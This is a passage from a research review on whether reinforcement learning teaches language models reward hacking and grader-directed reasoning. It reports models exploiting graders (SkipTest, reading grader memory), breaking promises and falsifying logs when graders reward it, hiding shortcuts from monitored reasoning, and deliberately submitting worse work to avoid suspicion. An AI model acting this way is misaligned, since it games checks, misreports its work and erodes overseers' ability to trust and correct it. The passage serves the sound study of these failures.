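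EleutherAI researchers measured models' ability to hack separately from their inclination to do so. They fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The researchers suspect that this weak inclination is why Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

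In a more extreme case from *Countdown-Code*, the researchers added a sentence describing the loophole to the training prompt, and the models exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, hacking almost disappeared. The models still had the ability, but they had learned to use it only when the prompt mentioned the loophole.

How often a working hack turns up during reinforcement learning depends on the model's ability and inclination, and also on the details of the hack. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models that learn to fool an AI judge, examined short strings that judges wrongly accept as correct answers. Some strings' success rates differed from the average for their general type by as much as 67 percentage points. A model may therefore have roughly the right idea and still never get rewarded for it, because the version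 it usually produces fails.

In other cases, a model may learn a specific hack without trying it during training. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training. Its probability of doing so still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from other obstacles to switch tools after a failure. A general habit of attacking the checker might similarly spread to graders that the model has never attacked. The habit would still have to succeed somewhere first, but searching the starting model for one specific hack could miss the habit.

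All these studies either added something to a model or removed something the researchers had put in. None removed what a model had learned from human text about unit tests, exit codes and equality functions before training it. That would be a closer test of the search view, which predicts that such a model would still learn to hack, but later. The test would be hard to run, because a model that doesn't know how tests work would not be very useful as a programmer.

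## Can training reach solutions the base model almost never samples?

Training can reinforce a hack only if it succeeds in some rollout, so much depends on how often the starting model produces it. Researchers have studied the same question for honest solutions in mathematics and programming, asking whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model almost never solves, or only makes rare solutions common. They have much more data on this than on hacks, because correct answers are easy to count.

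### Pass@k

Most of these studies use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of them miss both correct answers. So pass@3 is about 53%.

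Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in only 0.01%. Training raises average pass@1 from 6% to 45% but lowers average pass@128 from 96% to 51%. In 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves the first at least once and has a 92% chance of solving the second.

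Pass@1 measures what a model usually does, and pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring what it can do at all. As k grows, the trained model should keep its lead if training made new solutions available, but the base model should catch up if training only made existing solutions more frequent.

### Base models catch up at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, along with trained versions released by other teams. They drew 128 samples per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others.

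With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models were ahead. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples, then moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The overlap was slightly less complete in programming, where the trained model solved 20 problems in one range of about 50, including one that its starting model never solved.

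Yue and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 steps, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. This result counts against the search view, but it doesn't fit exact conditioning either, which can't make correct solutions to a training problem rarer. The fall looks more like the rich-get-richer effect. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

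The researchers then checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical ones. The test covers few problems, and it would also miss a single very unusual idea in a long, otherwise ordinary solution, which matters for hacks. A single step with a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%.

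Distillation gave a different result. A 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. Imitating a stronger model can therefore add solutions that the smaller model's own training did not find, much as the seeded models in *Countdown-Code* learned their hack from o4-mini.

Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Their models answered in a single turn, and they suggest that agents interacting with an environment over many turns might have experiences that go beyond the base model's prior. Most of the elaborate hacks on record come from multi-turn agents.

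### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@1024 may therefore reflect luck.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then read some of the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

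Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model the DAPO team trained from it, and used an 8B reasoning model to check each solution three times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the reasoning check, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data.

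The trained model's advantage was much smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. The checker may also favour the trained model, since Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training might have taught it to write reasoning in which this particular checker finds no errors. They inspected many cases by hand and agreed with the checker's rejections, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

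Guessing is less of a problem in programming because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that two 7B models stayed ahead of the distilled model they were trained from on most programming test sets, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. Yue and colleagues had seen starting models catch up in programming too, but they tested different trained models, so the result seems to depend on the training recipe.

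Wen and colleagues also give a short proof of why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that an attempt with faulty reasoning does. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage of correct reasoning in a large group is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

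This is positive whenever α is greater than β. The same formula applies to hacking if α is the pass rate of honest attempts and β is the pass rate of hacks. On a task where honest work passes 20% of the time and the hack always passes, α − β is −0.8, so training pushes the model towards the hack. The proof assumes that both kinds of attempt already occur, so it can't explain where a hack first comes from.

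### Longer runs and a trillion parameters

The run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. A short run may end before the model finds anything new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning can suddenly improve on unfamiliar problems late in training, which is called grokking.

Nvidia's ProRL team tried longer training. According to Wen and colleagues, the team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin.

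The choice of base model also matters. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that the trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of its base model as k increased to 128. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested came from the same project but were trained from Qwen and Llama models.

In the largest of these experiments, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Ring-Zero*) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model and tracked both pass@1 and pass@1024. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. Tang and colleagues describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase, and suggest that each side of the debate is right about a different part of training.

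The early rise means that some solutions too rare to appear in about a thousand attempts by the base model later became common enough to appear. That is evidence against the strict claim that everything a trained model can do shows up when its base model is sampled a realistic number of times. But the solutions may not have been new in kind. The base model rarely wrote long step-by-step derivations, and learning to write them would make many problems solvable without unfamiliar mathematics. Tang and colleagues call the patterns "dormant" and regard pretrained knowledge as a rigid upper bound on what this training can achieve. They didn't test that bound, which would require removing some knowledge from the base model and training it again.

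### Combining skills that a model learned separately

o3's attack on the GPU task combined two tricks, each of which an ordinary programmer might know. Several teams have studied such combinations with harmless skills, which they can teach or withhold.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but never practiced mixing them. Qu then tested them on 150 problems that each required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds. No model solved any of the problems in 64 attempts at each.

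After identical reinforcement learning on other mixed problems, two of the models still solved nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% of the test problems on a single attempt. Qu checked the training problems and found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the test problems would include a success less than half the time, so Gemma's score of zero before training had missed the rare successes that training needed.

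Supervised training on 100 examples of mixed problems also made a large difference for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had failed. It solved 6% of the test problems after this supervised training and 45% after the reinforcement learning that followed. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so training made more problems solvable within 64 attempts as well as making known solutions more reliable.

Other experiments also suggest that knowing separate skills may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve longer problems if they had already seen two-part ones, but it did not improve models that had seen only the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on separate operations with training on tasks that combine them, and concludes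 that training on separate operations doesn't teach a model how to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on individual mathematical skills, but unreliable gains on combinations of skills and almost no success on problems that require a new strategy.

These results make it less likely that search produces elaborate hacks by combining simpler ones learned on separate tasks. A model that learned to stop the clock on one task and to read the grader's memory on another would not necessarily combine them. It would probably have to try the combination by chance on a task that rewards it, and would try it more often if it had seen similar combinations before.

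*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also provides evidence for the search view. It uses Countdown, the number game behind *Countdown-Code*, with a grader that rewards only correct solutions. The researchers removed every training puzzle that required dividing two numbers and adding a third, or any longer pattern built on that one. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, a 1.5B model used the missing patterns successfully. It learned the three-number pattern before the four-number ones, as staged search predicts.

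*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that the trained model stays ahead of the starting model up to k = 512 when it already has the separate skills. When it lacks them, the starting model catches up by k = 32. Whether the starting model ever succeeded on the training tasks, as Gemma did, may explain the disagreement with *Select and Improve*. That difference would also explain why two of Qu's models failed where the third succeeded.

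### Setting the starting probability

Most of these experiments use whatever starting rate the model already has, but Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) set it deliberately in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Their target behaviour was producing a particular film quotation word for word. They fine-tuned some copies of each model towards the quotation and others against it, and left a third group unmodified. Then they trained all the copies with a reward for the exact quotation, and measured the rates before and after with 10,000 samples.

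| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Tuned towards quotation: before | Tuned towards quotation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The copies tuned against the quotation all started at 0% and stayed there. Among the others, the starting rate largely determined the outcome. The unmodified Qwen2-7B began to improve after about 40 steps and then learned quickly.

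The table doesn't show a universal threshold near 1%. The Olmo models that learned to hack after reading about it started at much lower rates. Qwen3-1.7B would probably have learned the quotation too in a run as long as R1-Zero's, which would contain about 25,000 examples of a behaviour with a 0.48% chance per sample.

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit for near misses, based on how many characters the model would have to change, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that the limits others have found come from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

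This is convincing for behaviours that are rare but measurable. Clay and colleagues go further and say that partial credit can teach behaviours the base model practically never shows, but their own results don't support this. The models that started at zero still ended at zero, even with partial credit. On the AIME problem, the model tuned against the right answer did learn to score about 0.6 out of 1. Completing all five steps earned that score, but so did one particular near-miss answer, so the model may have learned most of the solution or only the near miss.

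Partial credit could help a model learn to hack too. A grader that gives credit for each test passed would reward a model for disabling a single test, and could lead it step by step to disabling them all.

### The missing measurement for hacks

The same method would work for hacks. The key figures are how often the starting model produces a given hack in the training environment and how often that hack earns a reward there. Ordinary pass@k doesn't measure these, because it counts a hack that passes the tests the same as a real solution. Researchers would have to count the hack separately, preferably with a program that detects its signature, such as a SkipTest exception raised outside the test files.

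Gemma's hidden successes show that researchers should test on the actual training tasks, not a similar test set. They should also use the same sampling settings as the training run. Yue and colleagues trained their model at temperature 1.0 but tested it at 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and with top-p sampling at 0.95, which drops the least likely ones. If a hack begins with a token that has a 1% chance, and a single alternative has the other 99%, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes that token. The hack would then never appear in the test, however many samples the researchers drew, but would appear regularly in training.

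Suppose a company samples a million rollouts from the model that is about to enter reinforcement learning, and 30 of them earn a reward by raising SkipTest. A run of five million rollouts would then contain about 150 rewarded examples even if training never made the hack more common, so selection would be enough to explain its spread. If the company saw none in a million, and the hack appeared thousands of steps into training and then spread, earlier updates would probably have made it more likely. Repeating the count on checkpoints from the middle of the run would show when that happened, and comparing the starting rate with the base model's would show how much of it came from supervised fine-tuning.

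Ruling out a hack for a run like R1-Zero's would take about 16 million samples without the hack, three times as many as the run itself used. Qu proposes a test that needs fewer samples and would help with very rare hacks. It gives the model the first few steps of a known solution and measures how often the model completes the rest. If a model completes a SkipTest hack when given the first line, it can carry out the hack but seldom starts it on its own. If it can't complete the hack even then, it probably lacks some of the skill required.

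Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the run in which the early exit and SkipTest became dominant includes how often the model used them at the start. METR tested o3 only after its training. Anthropic's figure of 0.02% for Haiku overwriting a test function is the kind of starting rate needed, but it comes from a smaller model, on problems whose comments pointed out the weakness. The companies have the saved models and the environments, so they could measure starting rates without training anything new.

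### Why small open models may not settle it

Most of the evidence on pass@k comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained for hundreds of steps on mathematics. Large commercial runs differ in some ways that make them more likely to reach solutions the base model almost never samples, and in others that make them less likely to.

Reflection's run for Beam had over 200 times as many rollouts as the one by Yue and colleagues, so hacks that seem absent in a small study could turn up many times in a run that large.

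But larger models also start with more knowledge. A trillion-parameter base model has probably learned obscure details of pytest and GPU timing that a 7B model has not, and may already combine them occasionally. More of its hacks would then count as selection from the prior, even if they looked more inventive. Tang and colleagues found that their trillion-parameter model learned faster than a 104B model, scoring 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, compared with 72% after 5,200 for the smaller model. This could mean that scale helps a model search, or that it gives the model more to select from.

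Mathematics problems are also a poor stand-in for hackable environments, where one hack may work on thousands of tasks and an agent can repair a failed hack before the grader scores anything. Yue and colleagues' models could not repair a failed answer this way within an attempt, so their results may understate what an agent can reach in training.

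## Does reasoning about the grader come from human text?

Most of the techniques in the reported hacks are familiar to programmers, but a model might use one for an unusual reason. So the reasoning behind a hack has to be explained separately from the technique.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. The boat-racing program that circled for points was hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if it considers hard-coding the expected outputs, decides that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. The related term *metagaming* covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model acts on it.

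### Metagaming in o3's training

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. They gave saved versions of the model alignment tests that tempt it to deceive someone. In one test, Log Falsification, an agent has recorded values that break a limit and can avoid penalties by faking its report. In another, the model fills in a private survey that will decide its later powers, then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that rejects power-seeking models.

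During training, the share of attempts in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training tasks included no alignment tests. It never said this on hard engineering tasks, so it was not calling every task an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task.

Some of this reasoning was elaborate. Late in training, the model speculated that a program might score its log report by searching for keywords. On an impossible coding task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In the survey test, it wrote, "Hence we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward". It also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. This was a milder form of what o3 did when it took METR's answer from the grader's memory.

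In Log Falsification, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise is not explained by longer reasoning giving the model more chances to mention grading. The stakes made more difference. In one test, the model learns that a score above a threshold will stop its release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Talk of being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a score *below* the threshold would stop the release.

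Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful hacking stayed very low across all the training environments during this period, as far as OpenAI observed. So rewarded hacks probably don't explain why metagaming spread. Metagaming may have helped with honest work, since a programmer who expects hidden tests will handle more edge cases. Or training may have reinforced it only because it happened to appear in successful attempts.

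The model also never wrote like the "bad boy" persona that other researchers had found in misaligned models, and it showed no misaligned behaviour on two sets of questions taken from Anthropic's study of models that learned to hack. This counts against a version of the conditioning view in which training selects a malicious author, but it is compatible with an author who resembles an anxious exam candidate. However, the model took misaligned actions at a high rate in many of the alignment tests, and its reasoning often did not make clear why.

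The rise from 2% to 20.6% multiplies the odds of recognising an alignment test by about 13. Selection could easily produce a change of that size from behaviour the model already showed. But the 2% comes from a model that was already in reinforcement learning, so it does not measure the effect of human text alone.

### "Watchers" and "scoreboard"

The model's vocabulary is harder to trace to human text. Early in this part of training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses meant some form of oversight or scoring outside the task's scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this, because the words look ordinary in a sentence.

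The model also used "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, and wrote it more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests examined most closely. METR had noticed similar references to Redwood Research in GPT-5's reasoning. This term does have an obvious human source, since Redwood Research publishes work on AI safety and the model's training data presumably included some of it, or discussions of it. People also stretch names this way, as when they call any vacuum cleaner a hoover.

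A person might also choose the metaphors "watchers" and "scoreboard", but exact conditioning would not explain why they became common. Suppose two chains of thought are identical except that one says "graders" and the other says "watchers". They lead to the same answer and earn the same reward, so exact conditioning should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The rich-get-richer effect would favour whichever word was more common at the start. The rarer word could still spread if it happened to appear in successful attempts early on and training reinforced it along with everything else in them.

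Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why nothing need prevent this. They define a model's language drift as its divergence from human language, averaged over prompts x:

drift(π) = E[KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Supervised fine-tuning, where the model has to match fixed examples, provably limits how far the chain of thought can drift from ordinary language. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer provably sets no limit, as long as the answers don't get worse.

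The proof shows only what could happen. It covers every sequence of models whose reward never falls, including many that gradient-based training would never produce, and it leaves out any KL penalty. Its measure of drift is also very broad, because drift is large whenever a model gives very little probability to things people write. A model that always reasoned in the same plain, terse English would therefore have a high score.

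Their experiments address the question more directly. When the base model could not already do a task, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised fine-tuning. In one example, a small Llama model trained on grade-school mathematics confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Separate runs with the same starting model and data also came to use words differently from one another. If unusual words came directly from human text, separate runs should mostly settle on the same ones.

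OpenAI's models don't fit this pattern perfectly. The odd use of "illusions" appears both in o3's reasoning from this run and in a nearly unreadable passage that METR found in GPT-5's reasoning. GPT-5 might have picked up the usage from training data that contained an earlier model's reasoning, or both models might have picked it up from something their training had in common. OpenAI has not published enough about either model's training to tell.

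### Teaching two copies opposite facts

A model's statements about its grader are an imperfect guide to its behaviour, because it may act on a belief without stating it or state a belief and not act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

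They used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method the UK AI Security Institute had used to teach models about hacks. Their invented articles, memos and transcripts described what various parties wanted but never showed a model complying, because the model being trained might simply have imitated it. They also kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model would probably recognise them as part of a test.

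Suppose the documents say that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. Preliminary experiments had run into this second possibility. So the researchers put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Writing R for the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

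gap = R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. The researchers averaged over tasks and habits using log odds instead of percentages, so that a habit that was already very common or very rare would still count.

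They applied this to four checkpoints from the o3 run, again without safety training. They used three harmless coding-style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of parties in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each other party grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

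If later checkpoints had just followed all the documents more closely, all the gaps should have grown. Learning the documents better could still have magnified the early model's existing preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, along with longer reasoning and several others, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. The trend was clear on two of their four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

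### Promises that depend on the grader

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

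| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the two beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Both late copies mostly followed what they had learned about the grader over what they had learned about OpenAI's leadership. The 87% rate was close to the late model's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. The gap in Log Falsification was also small early in training and large later.

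In one transcript, the late model noted that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, considered whether the grader would check for this, and decided that it would only run unit tests. The model then made a commitment and broke it. Similarly, o3 admitted to METR that its hack was not what the user wanted.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have been strong enough to overcome that.

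Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent check. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to edit their unit tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to hack seems to have made both models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, though Kimi much less so.

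These results support the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking, but they are weaker evidence about its origin. The early o3 checkpoint already favoured the grader somewhat, and the study did not include o3's base model. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. Much of this behaviour may therefore have been in place before the gap grew.

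### Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

In December 2026, vigji reported no such increase in Olmo 3 after a project for ARENA, an AI safety training course. vigji released the code, the documents and every test output, so others can check the work.

This is evidence against a universal rule, but it has limits. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the set-up is poor. The effect can be small even in a model known to hack. Kimi's gap was only 15 points after training that explicitly rewarded hacks. Olmo 3 may also have picked up some of the tendency by imitating other reasoning models before its own reinforcement learning, which was probably much less extensive than o3's.

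Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the positive result comes from a single run of a single model family. Meinke, who supervised their study, nevertheless writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites the Hugging Face incident, arguing that training had surely never rewarded breaking into that company's systems, so the models must have generalised from pursuing a high score. That is plausible, but a learned habit of looking for ready-made solutions could also have led to the break-in without any reasoning about a grader.

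Olmo 3 seems to have learned to produce text about being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) used five safety benchmarks to measure how often the model's output stated that it was being evaluated. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

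A reader of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* suspected that part of the early jump in eval awareness came from a change of judge model between stages. The author replied that the same judge, GPT-5 mini, had scored every stage in the post. Base models also rarely write out their reasoning about a prompt, which could help explain the low rate in pretraining.

The rise during supervised fine-tuning is hard to attribute to either human text or reinforcement learning, because Olmo was largely imitating those other reasoning models. The later rise is consistent with selection, since the behaviour was already present. Together with vigji's result, it also suggests that a model can mention tests more often without becoming noticeably more likely to do what it predicts the grader will reward.

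### Awareness that models leave unstated

A model can also state its awareness less often even if what it tracks hasn't changed. After o3's later training, which included safety training, metagaming in Log Falsification dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. On the impossible coding task, metagaming hardly fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

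Training directly against reasoning about the grader could teach a model to hide it. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. Early in training, the model also speculated openly about what a grader might check. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious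 if anyone checks".

A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, Apollo's post about the contrastive study, quotes at length from the joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For the card, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity in sentences, and compared their results with those of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the same kind of activity. Unstated grader awareness was common in some training environments, especially coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. Usually the model passively believed that someone would grade the work, but in some cases it seemed to be acting deliberately to satisfy the grader.

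Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness while the model worked. This lowered the model's reward and reduced some habits that the graders encouraged, mostly superficial ones of style and presentation. It did not make the model strikingly more misaligned. Højmark and colleagues add that, according to the card, unstated reasoning about graders grew over training.

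Anthropic's measurements don't depend on what the model writes, so these findings make it less likely that reinforcement learning only taught models to voice thoughts they already had. The findings also link awareness of the grader to reward. But the commenter notes that natural language autoencoders produce many false positives, and Anthropic could not find the same awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into interpretable features. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also caution that a model can be aware of a grader without seeking its approval.

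### Exam-takers and private slang

Human text contains many examples of people reasoning about how they will be graded. Students ask whether something will be on the test, study old marking schemes and write what they think the examiner wants to read. Job applicants and employees facing an audit do much the same. The commenter on Apollo's post suggests that tasks phrased like school exercises may call up what a model has read about being graded. The commenter also suggests that a model told it is an AI assistant may draw on textbooks that describe how such assistants are trained to maximise reward. In that case, the model would be using what people wrote about AI to predict how an AI like itself would think.

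Much of o3's behaviour resembles that of an exam candidate. Someone guessing what an examiner wants usually still does the work, which would explain why metagaming could increase while hacking stayed rare. Exam candidates also think harder about the examiner when the result has consequences for them, and few are malicious. But this explanation could also fit very different behaviour, which weakens it, because human text also contains candidates who cheat, refuse to cooperate or never think about the examiner.

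The growth with training is weaker evidence for search than it may seem. Training could make reasoning about graders common because it is useful on many tasks, as in the toy model of reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*, even if the model didn't invent the idea. But the amount of this reasoning has no evident human source. People who are asked to falsify a log don't usually wonder which keywords a scoring program will look for, and an ordinary programmer doesn't search a client's computer for a hidden grader. An unusually suspicious person might do both, so the model could have seen examples, but what the average writer would do is a poor predictor of what the late model did.

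The private vocabulary is better evidence that training went beyond human text, but it is evidence about o3's words more than its ideas, since a new word can name an old idea. It seems most likely that o3 learned the idea of an unseen examiner from people, that reward made the idea far more common, and that some of the words for it drifted because nothing in the reward kept the wording fixed.

OpenAI could test this by giving o3's base model the same alignment tests, with the first few lines of a chain of thought to get it to reason, and counting how often it mentions a grader. OpenAI could also repeat the training several times from that base model. If the resulting models all reasoned about graders but used different words, the idea would probably have come from the base model or from pressures common to the training tasks, and the differences in wording from chance. Pretraining one copy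 of the base model without text about exams, audits and AI training could then help separate the base model's contribution from the effect of the tasks.
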